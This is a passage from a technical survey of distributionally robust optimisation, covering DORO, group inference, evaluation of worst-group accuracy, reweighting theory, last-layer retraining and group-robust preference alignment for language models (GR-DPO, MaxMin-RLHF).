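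Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found signs of this problem in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Models trained on about 5,000 records with either CVaR or chi-squared DRO were less accurate than those trained with ERM, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups. Accuracy also jumped up and down during training, even though the robust loss, which was the training objective, fell steadily.

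They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became much worse again, while ERM hardly changed.

The second half of this experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. In the first half, they removed 1,000 examples, a fifth of the data, and many of these may have been correct records of people who behaved unexpectedly. ERM predicts only about 69% of test cases correctly, so reoffending is hard to predict even from accurate records.

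### Dropping the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is called DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes Huber's contamination model, with a share $\varepsilon$ of bad data in the training set. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$, and for each batch of $n$ examples the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Drop the $\varepsilon n$ examples with the highest losses, rounding the number down.
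3. Find the best threshold $\eta$ for the CVaR or chi-squared objective on the remaining examples.
4. Take a gradient step on that objective.

The dropped examples can return in a later batch if the model has learned to predict them better. Because of the rounding, a batch of fewer than 200 examples loses none at $\varepsilon=0.005$.

In the sample with the mistyped record, dropping one record brings the CVaR estimate at $\alpha=0.1$ back from 10 to 5. But the method can distinguish errors from minority members only by their losses. If it drops six records, it removes the error and five genuine tens, and the estimate falls to 4.3. If it drops ten, no tens are left and the estimate is 0, which is worse for the minority than ERM.

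Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, on recognising blond hair in CelebA, and on recognising toxic online comments in CivilComments. Each entry gives the worst group's accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% (69.3%) | 53.9% (95.0%) | 64.6% (92.0%) |
| CVaR | 68.2% (68.5%) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 63.9% (89.1%) |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% (69.4%) | 72.2% (92.9%) | 68.0% (90.5%) |
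| Chi-squared | 67.3% (67.9%) | 67.8% (83.9%) | 65.6% (90.1%) |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2% (69.6%) | 68.3% (82.2%) | 67.2% (90.1%) |

DORO helped most clearly with CVaR on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points and recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. With the chi-squared objective on the same data, worst-group accuracy rose by half a point, well within the margin of error, and average accuracy fell. DORO also made training steadier, though not as steady as ERM. With CVaR on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across training epochs fell from 21 points to 17, compared with 9 for ERM.

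The chi-squared results may understate how well that objective can perform, because the researchers used a larger radius than necessary. For subpopulations of 10%, their formula, $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, gives a radius of 40.5, but an earlier section showed that 4.5 is enough. At 40.5 the adversary can put all the weight on about 1% of the examples, where errors have more influence.

The results also depend on group labels. The training algorithms did not use them, but Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the best model from each run with group-labelled validation data. They tried choosing models without the labels, for instance by the lowest CVaR on validation data, and found none of the strategies satisfactory.

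The results are sensitive to the choice of $\varepsilon$. On CelebA, with $\alpha=0.2$, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell when the method dropped more of the data. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. But their smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so accuracy would also be expected to fall if the method had begun to discard minority members.

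Their theory gives little reassurance for groups this small. If the average squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$, they bound the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share. At $\alpha=0.008$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, this is about $27\sigma$. Even without any robust training, the group's average loss could not exceed $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, or about $11\sigma$, because a larger loss would push the average squared loss above $\sigma^2$. The bound adds information only when $\varepsilon$ is below roughly a ninth of $\alpha$.

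They also prove that if the fourth power of the loss has a finite average, the excess worst-case risk from contamination is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-squared, and that no method can improve on these powers. Removing 15 of every 16 errors from the data cuts the bound to an eighth for CVaR but only to a half for chi-squared, so CVaR is the safer choice for dirty data.

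### Averaging over similar inputs

A mislabelled example usually has correctly labelled neighbours, whereas a model that fails a minority tends to fail on many similar people. Suppose one of ten people with similar inputs has the wrong label. The model has a loss of 10 on that person and 0 on the other nine, so the average loss is 1. If the model has a loss of 5 on each of another ten people with inputs similar to each other's, their average is 5. An adversary that selects by individual loss picks the mislabelled person first, while one that selects by average loss among similar people picks the second ten.

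Duchi and colleagues build on this idea with an input-only uncertainty set. They assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and minimise the CVaR of the expected loss at each input:

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\Big]\right\}$$

In their example, the model predicts $|x|$ with a straight line through the origin. Most of the population (85%) have inputs between 0 and 1 and very noisy outcomes. The other 15% have inputs between −1 and 0 and no noise. ERM gives a slope of 1, with an average absolute error of 1 for the minority and 0.80 for the majority. Reducing the slope to 0.5 would lower the minority's error to 0.75 and raise the majority's only to 0.83. CVaR on individual losses mostly selects majority members with unusually large noise, which no slope can predict. The input-only version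 ignores the noise in individual outcomes and finds a line that suits both groups.

The difficulty is estimating the expected loss at an input. If several annotators can label the same input, the developer can average their losses. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues use the restriction mentioned earlier, that similar inputs must have similar weights, which in effect spreads each example's loss across its neighbours. A smoothness setting limits how quickly the weights can change between inputs. When the limit is zero, all the weights must be equal and the method becomes ERM. With no limit, it becomes ordinary DRO on individual losses.

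Similar inputs are rare when there are many variables. With the researchers' recommended settings, the estimation error is guaranteed to fall at a rate of only $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $d$ input variables, so under this guarantee, halving the error with ten variables takes about 2,000 times as much data. The method did much better in simulations. In extended versions of the example, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than both ERM and ordinary DRO, with as few as 500 examples when there were up to ten variables and with more than 1,000 when there were 50. However, the method was helped by extra data, as the researchers chose the smoothness setting using 1,000 additional inputs with 100 outcomes each. They also report good performance on unseen subpopulations in real data on word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

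The method needs a variable for every pair of examples, or 100 million for a dataset of 10,000. It also can't correct some errors, because a record with a corrupted input may lie far from all the others and have no neighbours to share its loss with. The method assumes that inputs and labels keep the same relation across groups, which can fail if a hidden variable such as income affects reoffending and differs between groups. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a setting for how much hidden variables can change the expected loss at an input. Larger values bring the method closer to ordinary DRO and make it more sensitive to noise again.

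### Inferring the groups

Many researchers instead try to guess the groups and then apply Group DRO or a similar method. Jo and colleagues, whose own method requires labels, reviewed this work in 2025. The approaches differ mainly in the evidence they use:

- High losses. JTT, from 2021, and several related methods treat the examples that a model predicts badly as the minority.
- Similar features. Some methods cluster the neural network's internal representations of the examples.
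- Comparison with other data. GIC, from 2024, looks for misleading features by comparing the training set with a carefully chosen reference dataset.
- A few known labels. SSA, from 2022, and PG-DRO, from 2023, use a small validation set to find the groups.

Methods that rely on high losses share DRO's weakness, because a wrong label also produces a high loss. Clustering avoids this, but it can find a group only if the network represents that group's members differently from other examples. A method from 2024 comes closer to separating harmful examples from rare ones by removing the training examples that most reduce worst-group accuracy, rather than those with the highest losses. However, the developer needs group labels for at least some of the data to measure this effect.

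Bad records can distort the estimate even when a method guesses the groups perfectly. If it correctly puts the nine tens and the mistyped 100 in one group, Group DRO returns an estimate of 19, which is further from the correct values than the 10 that CVaR gives at $\alpha=0.1$. The estimate stays at 19, the small group's mean, because that group's average squared error there is 729, the lowest it can reach, and this is still higher than the majority's 361. Subtracting the lowest error that each group can reach, as in the excess-loss methods, lowers the estimate to 9.5, and correcting the typing error lowers it to 5.

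## Testing for uniform performance and comparing with simpler methods

After training a robust model, the developer must check that it works for every subpopulation and that a simpler method wouldn't have done as well. Average accuracy isn't enough to establish either. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained an ordinary network to detect breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals. In 98% of the training images, the diagnosis could be predicted from the colour cast of the hospital's equipment. The network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but its accuracy on test images was 9% in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

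### A test protocol

A fair comparison needs the following steps:

1. Define the groups before looking at any results, and use the same groups for every method.
2. Collect enough test examples in each group. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 examples and 2 points with 400.
3. Tune every method, including ERM, with the same effort and the same validation data. Each method needs its own settings, since the strong weight decay that helped Group DRO on Waterbirds made ERM worse.
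4. Train each model several times and report how much the results vary.
5. Report average accuracy, the accuracy of each group with an interval, and the tail loss.
6. State whether the method used group labels for training, for choosing the model, for both or for neither.

The average shows how much overall performance fell in exchange for the extra robustness. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone thought to label, so the developer also needs the tail loss, which is CVaR on the test data. The tail loss has to be calculated with a graded loss such as the logistic loss. Under the 0–1 loss, if a model is wrong in 6% of cases, the worst tenth consists of all those errors plus another 4% of cases that it got right. CVaR is therefore 60% whether the errors all fall on one group or are spread evenly across groups, so it gives no information beyond the average.

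The last step matters because a method can train without group labels and still depend on them. DORO's results, for example, came from models chosen with labelled validation data.

### Why the observed minimum misleads

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, and the test set has 100 examples per group. Some groups will score above 80% by chance and others below. The lowest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true value, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 74%, even though the model is equally accurate in every group. The table gives the expected worst-group accuracy for other test sets when every group's true accuracy is 80%.

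| Number of groups | 100 examples per group | 1,000 examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 79% |
| 10 | 74% | 78% |
| 50 | 71% | 77% |

Worst-group figures from test sets with different numbers or sizes of groups are therefore not comparable. Even on the same test set, the bias is greatest for models with uniform performance. A second model might have a true accuracy of 78% in one group and 95% in the other nine. Its observed minimum is about 78% on average, because only one group is likely to have the lowest observed accuracy. It will usually score higher on this measure than the uniform model above, although its true worst-group accuracy is lower.

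One remedy is to split the test data, find the worst group on one half and measure its accuracy on the other. For the uniform model this gives 80% on average. If the groups do differ, the group that looks worst on the first half is sometimes not the true worst group, so the result tends to be a little too high.

Another remedy is to give every group an interval wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be correct at once. With ten groups, ten lower limits at 99.5% confidence are all correct with a probability of at least 95%. If the lowest score is 74 out of 100, its lower limit is about 61%, and the developer can claim with 95% confidence that no group's accuracy is below 61%.

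Choosing the group where ERM scored worst and then testing DRO on it causes a similar problem. Part of ERM's low score is due to chance, so a model that is no better will tend to score higher on that group, unless both models fail on the same examples.

Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data can also select the wrong model, especially when groups are small. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with little data, and most of their minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. If one model has a true accuracy of 70% on such a group and another has 40%, the better model scores higher on two validation images only 56% of the time. The two tie 31% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 12% of the time.

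When Delzer and Bender used Group DRO to correct a network that recognised smiles, worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by clustering. Yet only 20% of the images that the clustering assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender think tiny validation groups are the most likely explanation when inferred labels give better results than correct ones.

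### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Even a perfect test may find no difference between DRO and ERM, because in classification they can have the same solution. As described earlier, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball depends only on the ordinary error rate. They also proved a version for the smoother losses that developers train on, such as the logistic loss.

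The robust classifier makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution wherever the adversary puts any weight. Suppose that 90% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, but a model rates "healthy" as more likely for them. Its loss is then higher on the sick patients, so the adversary gives each of them at least as much weight as each healthy one. The sick still account for at least 90% of the weight among these patients. The model could therefore lower its loss by rating "sick" as more likely, so it can't be the minimax solution.

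This argument treats each set of symptoms separately, so it needs a model that can make any prediction for any input. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the true distribution and that the function $f$ in the divergence is differentiable. A linear classifier trained on limited data doesn't meet these conditions, because improving its predictions for one group may worsen them for another.

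For limited models, Hu and colleagues prove only that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which grows faster as predictions get worse. For the chi-squared ball, the steeper loss is $\tfrac12(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, with $\eta$ held at its final value. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the logistic loss is 4.6, five times the loss at a probability of 40%. With $\eta=0.2$, the steeper loss is 38 times as large at 1% as at 40%. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification DRO mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

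That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. ERM with a steeper loss can select a different, and sometimes more useful, classifier than ERM with the original loss. It did so in Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with typed digits, where a linear classifier had to compromise between typed and handwritten images. The objection is even weaker in regression, because developers usually train and test with the same loss, so a lower worst-case loss is already their goal.

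Hu and colleagues' own solution is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups. They suggest using the resulting worst-case error as a test measure as well. For a chi-squared ball (without the factor of one half) whose radius $\rho$ is not too large, it equals

$$\text{average error}+\sqrt{\rho}\times\text{standard deviation of the group errors}$$

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. Take the earlier example of one classifier that is wrong for everyone in a 10% minority and nobody else, and another that is wrong on 11% of cases in every group. At $\rho=0.5$ the first scores 31% and the second 11%.

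They compared the methods using linear models and a KL ball of radius 0.5. In the table, the groups are the classes to be predicted. Each entry gives the ordinary error rate, followed by the error rate under the worst mix of groups.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO over examples | DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
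| Satimage | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0%, 14.4% | 11.5%, 15.9% | 12.7%, 13.8% |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, DRO over groups had the lowest worst-mix error, and in the other it practically tied with ERM. DRO over individual examples had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve and a lower worst-mix error in only two. However, the test suited the group method, which had been trained for exactly the shift that the researchers measured.

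### Why the weights may not matter in the end

Unlike linear models with limited flexibility, large neural networks can fit every training example with many different parameter settings. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed that, under certain conditions, training reaches the same one of these models whatever weights the examples have.

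A small example shows the mechanism. A linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The input (1, 0, 1) has target 1, and the input (0, 1, 1) has target 0. Infinitely many models fit both, including (1, 0, 0). But under squared loss, every gradient step adds some multiple of the two inputs to the parameters, which therefore always have the form

$$a\,(1,0,1)+b\,(0,1,1)$$

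Only $a=2/3$ and $b=-1/3$ fit both targets, so training can only end at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the model fit it sooner but doesn't change where training ends.

The proof for linear models assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, and that the training error falls to zero. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of digits with a model of 784 parameters. ERM, fixed weights that balanced the two classes, and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. For neural networks trained with squared loss, the difference between the predictions of reweighted training and ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows, provided the example weights settle at positive values.

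Classification differs slightly because the logistic loss never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. In a linear model, their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. The example weights again don't affect this direction, as long as none of them falls to zero. CVaR gives no weight to examples with low losses, so it may not meet this condition.

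For wide networks trained with squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, its predictions provably differ from ERM's by at most the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Regularisation therefore has to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably before the weights can matter much, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

Those same experiments also provide some evidence for Group DRO. With early stopping it did far better than ERM, and on Waterbirds it was well ahead even after both networks had fitted all the training data. The theory doesn't predict the second gap. It covers networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, whereas the features an ordinary network learns can depend on how the training examples are weighted.

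Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies from 2021 in which methods for distribution shift rarely did significantly better than ERM, even with early stopping. One of these, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, tested domain generalisation, where the test data come from environments absent from training. Group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training groups, which don't include such environments. The result therefore shows that the set is too small for that problem, but it doesn't show that the method fails within the set.

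Changing the loss function is another way to make the weights affect the trained model. Suppose two training inputs are at right angles and of equal length, and one has eight times the weight of the other. With the logistic loss, the extra weight adds only about 2 units to that example's score for the correct label, which soon becomes negligible because both scores grow without limit. With a loss that falls like one over the score, the weighted example's score ends up twice as high as the other's and stays that way. A group with more weight then keeps a wider margin on its side of the boundary.

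### DRO as data rebalancing

If the weights do matter, a developer may be able to find them without an adversary. The first section described Słowik and Bottou's proof that DRO solutions correspond to fixed mixtures of the groups. They also proved a converse, that any model that minimises the average loss on a mixture, at least locally, also solves a DRO problem in which the developer subtracts a suitable reference loss from each group's loss.

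Model A, for instance, has the lower average loss in the training mix, so ERM selects it. With reference losses of 1 for the majority and 5 for the minority, DRO also selects A, because model A's highest excess loss is 0 and model B's is 0.5. Calling a model "distributionally robust" therefore means little unless the developer also states the reference losses.

Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each subpopulation to find the lowest loss achievable on that subpopulation. If any of these losses is unacceptable, DRO can't help, and the developer should look for better data or a better model. Otherwise, they become the reference losses for DRO. After a trial release, the developer inspects the examples on which the model is least accurate to look for overlooked subpopulations.

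The simplest fixed mixture gives every group an equal share. In the earlier sample of 90 zeros and 10 tens, equal shares give an estimate of 5, the same as DRO with a large radius. The two methods can differ when one group is harder to predict. In the earlier regression example with a much noisier minority, equal shares give a slope of 5, with an expected squared error of 26 for the majority and 66 for the minority. Group DRO gives a slope of 7, which corresponds to a 70% share for the minority and makes both errors 50. When applied to excess losses, group DRO also gives a slope of 5, so equal shares are worse here only if the developer cares about raw loss.

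### Balancing and newer methods on benchmarks

On image benchmarks, balancing improves worst-group accuracy nearly as much as Group DRO does. The table gives worst-group accuracies from Park and colleagues, who took some of the figures from earlier papers. ReSample only changes how often training draws each kind of example.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
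| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| ReSample | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

ReSample achieves at least 90% of Group DRO's improvement over ERM on every dataset, and the remaining difference on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs. Słowik and Bottou cite an unpublished 2021 report by David Lopez-Paz with a similar finding. They suggest thinking of regularisation as replacing each training example with a cloud of similar ones. A network can't fit the whole cloud perfectly, so the group losses stay above zero and both balancing and DRO can still affect training.

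LISA, which blends examples from different subpopulations, and PDE, which enlarges the training set in stages, do much better than Group DRO on Waterbirds. But PDE is worse than ERM on MetaShift, while Group DRO is at least as good as ERM on all four datasets. SCER, Park and colleagues' own method, keeps the worst-group loss and adds a penalty for using features that vary between groups of the same class, so its success partly supports keeping the DRO objective.

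### Last-layer retraining with very little data

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko and colleagues, needs even fewer resources. The developer trains a network with ERM, then retrains only its last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This assumes that the network has already learned the useful features but gives the misleading ones too much influence. According to Delzer and Bender, DFR matched methods such as Group DRO in the original experiments, using a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

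Delzer and Bender tested DFR and Group DRO under much harsher conditions, with about 1,000 images per dataset for training and validation. They also tested three methods based on explaining the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the misleading feature and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD alters images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then labels the altered images, and those where only a misleading feature has changed are added to the training data. The table shows their results averaged over nine versions of five datasets, with correct group labels provided to every method that needs them.

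| Method | Mean of the four group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (ERM) | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of the nine cases, but it needed hundreds of passes through the data, sometimes more than a thousand, whereas DFR usually needed only a few. The datasets were small, so even the longest runs took less than two hours.

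The set-up put both methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, instead of using it from the start. They also gave DFR images from the original training set, although its inventors recommend new ones. In most cases, DFR had 32 images that the network already classified perfectly, which left almost no loss to learn from. DFR did best on a dataset of ovarian follicles, where its worst-group accuracy of 70.8% was the highest of any method. On that dataset, it had 93 images per group, and the network initially got 18% of them wrong.

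The averages don't account for the advantage CFKD gained from its teacher, a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. This network stood in for a human expert and evaluated about 4,000 altered images for each dataset of 1,000. A developer who can obtain that many expert judgements might also be able to collect more examples from the minority. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so an independent test would be valuable.

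Some of the differences are also very small. On one version of the blond-hair task, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 39.4%. The group had 165 test images, so Group DRO classified only two more of them correctly.

### Choosing between the methods

Balanced sampling is a sensible first choice when the developer has group labels and the groups are about equally difficult. Group DRO is worth the additional tuning when equal shares aren't the right mixture and the developer can regularise the network strongly, as with MultiNLI in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. DFR is the quickest correction for a network that is already trained, but it needs a balanced set of new examples large enough to represent each group.

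When group labels are unavailable, these comparisons give little reason to use an f-divergence ball with a network that can fit all its training data. There is more reason to use one for regression, and for simple classifiers that can't perform equally well on all subpopulations, provided the data contain few errors. ERM remains the better choice if only average performance matters.

No choice of weights makes up for a group with only eight training images. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the method that added new examples was the most successful.

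## Aligning a language model with groups that disagree

In the classification examples so far, every photograph had one correct label, so a good enough model could in principle serve all the groups. But people who compare a language model's responses may want different things. If one group prefers short answers and another prefers detailed ones, no single answer is the favourite of both, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group.

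### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually collect preferences in pairs. The language model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person picks one of them, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, explains such choices by giving each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that someone picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the rewards:

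$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2.2 means 90%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. It then trains the language model, or policy $\pi$, to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this step:

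$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The best policy for the problem above multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turned round, this says that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the reward loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

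$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In their standard forms, both methods average over all the comparisons, so they are versions of ERM.

### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 90% of people always pick response A over response B, and the other 10% always pick B. The reward model that best fits the pooled comparisons gives A a 90% chance of winning, so A's reward is higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy produces A 90% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, a common value, the odds become $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. The policy then almost never produces the response the minority prefers, even though the reward model correctly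 estimates the minority's share of the choices.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this disadvantage comes from the training objective itself, so corrections after deployment leave the cause in place. Averaging is also not a neutral default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors already amounts to a rule for combining preferences, though nobody chose it openly.

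A third response makes the choice of rule clearer. Let C be a compromise that everyone values at 0.7.

| Response | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Averaging picks A. Maximin, which maximises the value to the worst-off group, picks C. Moving from A to C lowers the value to each member of the majority by 0.3 and raises it for each member of the minority by 0.7. Averaging would also pick C if the minority made up more than 30% of the population, but maximin picks it whatever the minority's size. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into one decision, maximin is known as the egalitarian rule.

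### GR-DPO: naming the group in the prompt

If the model knows who is asking, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority, and nobody has to settle for C. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group's name or description to every prompt and minimise the DPO loss of the worst group. If $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, the objective is

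$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Training uses the same kind of multiplicative weight update as Group DRO.

Proposition 2 in the paper shows that a robust version of RLHF has the same best policy as the ordinary version. If the developer replaces the average over groups with the worst group in the second step of RLHF, the best policy still multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the same GR-DPO loss follows. This is because each prompt includes the group's name, so prompts from different groups are never identical. An unrestricted policy can choose its answer for people in Egypt without affecting its answer for people in Japan. It can therefore be the best possible policy for every group at once, and no reweighting of the groups can improve on it.

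Because the prompt names the group, the model can give each group its own answer, and GR-DPO doesn't have to settle a conflict of values over a single shared one. Groups compete only because a real model has shared parameters and limited data. A parameter change that improves the answers for one country may worsen them for another, and the model may learn the preferences of a group with few comparisons poorly. GR-DPO protects groups from this poor learning.

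The objective also has the weakness described earlier for groups of unequal difficulty, because it uses raw loss instead of excess loss. If the members of one group split evenly on every pair, no policy can get that group's expected loss below 0.69. If another group splits 90 to 10, its loss can fall as low as 0.33. GR-DPO would therefore keep favouring the first group.

### The test on five countries

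Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using survey questions on politics, religion, technology and other topics. The groups were people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each prompt named a country and asked the model to select an answer.

The researchers used GR-IPO, a variant that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. If every recorded comparison of two responses has the same winner, DPO can keep lowering its loss by driving the loser's probability towards zero. The squared loss is instead lowest at a fixed gap between the two responses. Averaged over five training runs, GR-IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst group than ordinary IPO, and the losses of the five groups were closer together. Two groups were already behind before preference training, which the researchers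 attribute to the base model, and GR-IPO gave these groups more weight.

The results appear only in charts, and the test set for each country is a tenth of its data, just 31 to 71 questions. The labels also simplified the survey greatly. For each question, the country's most popular answer counted as preferred and a randomly chosen other answer as rejected, so a 51 to 49 split produced the same label as a 95 to 5 split. The stated aim was to match each country's distribution of opinion, but these labels train the model only towards the most common opinion, leaving out minority opinions within each country.

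In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method's advantage depended on how the groups differed. When they differed only in size, weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size did nearly as well as GR-DPO, and in one setting it exactly matched GR-IPO. GR-DPO had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some of those settings, though, GR-IPO overfitted and chose worse responses for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

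### MaxMin-RLHF: finding hidden groups and sharing one policy

Often the developer doesn't know which group a person belongs to and has to give everyone the same policy. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, address this case. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. A group's alignment gap is the difference between what a policy trained for that group alone would achieve and what the pooled policy achieves, judged by the group's own rewards and including the KL penalty. The theorem states that this gap is at least

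$$\text{constant}\times\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-q)}{\beta^2}$$

where $q$ is the group's share of the comparisons. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how much further the group's preferences lie from some other group's than any third group's do. With two groups, it is simply the distance between their preferences. The gap is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. (The proof squares the error in the rewards, which suggests that $\varepsilon(1-q)$ should be squared as well. That would make the bound weaker but wouldn't change its direction.)

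"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem. It shows that a pooled reward model misrepresents the groups, but a maximin policy has alignment gaps too. In the example above, C leaves both groups 0.3 short of their favourites. When groups want different answers, any single policy leaves at least one of them short, and maximin only changes how the shortfall is divided.

The method has two stages. The first uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and fitting a model to each group:

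1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose someone chose the shorter response in eight of ten pairs. A reward model that ignores length gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so all ten choices have a probability of about 0.001. A model that favours the shorter response 80% of the time gives them a probability of $0.8^8\times0.2^2$, or about 0.007. This is higher, so the person joins the second model's group. With only one or two comparisons per person, the assignment would be little better than a guess.

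The second stage trains one policy by reinforcement learning. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for an 80% majority that liked positive reviews and a 20% minority that liked short ones. Training with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This shows that pooling the two groups' data had hidden the minority's preference. The test is weaker evidence about groups whose preferences conflict, because a review can easily be both positive and short.

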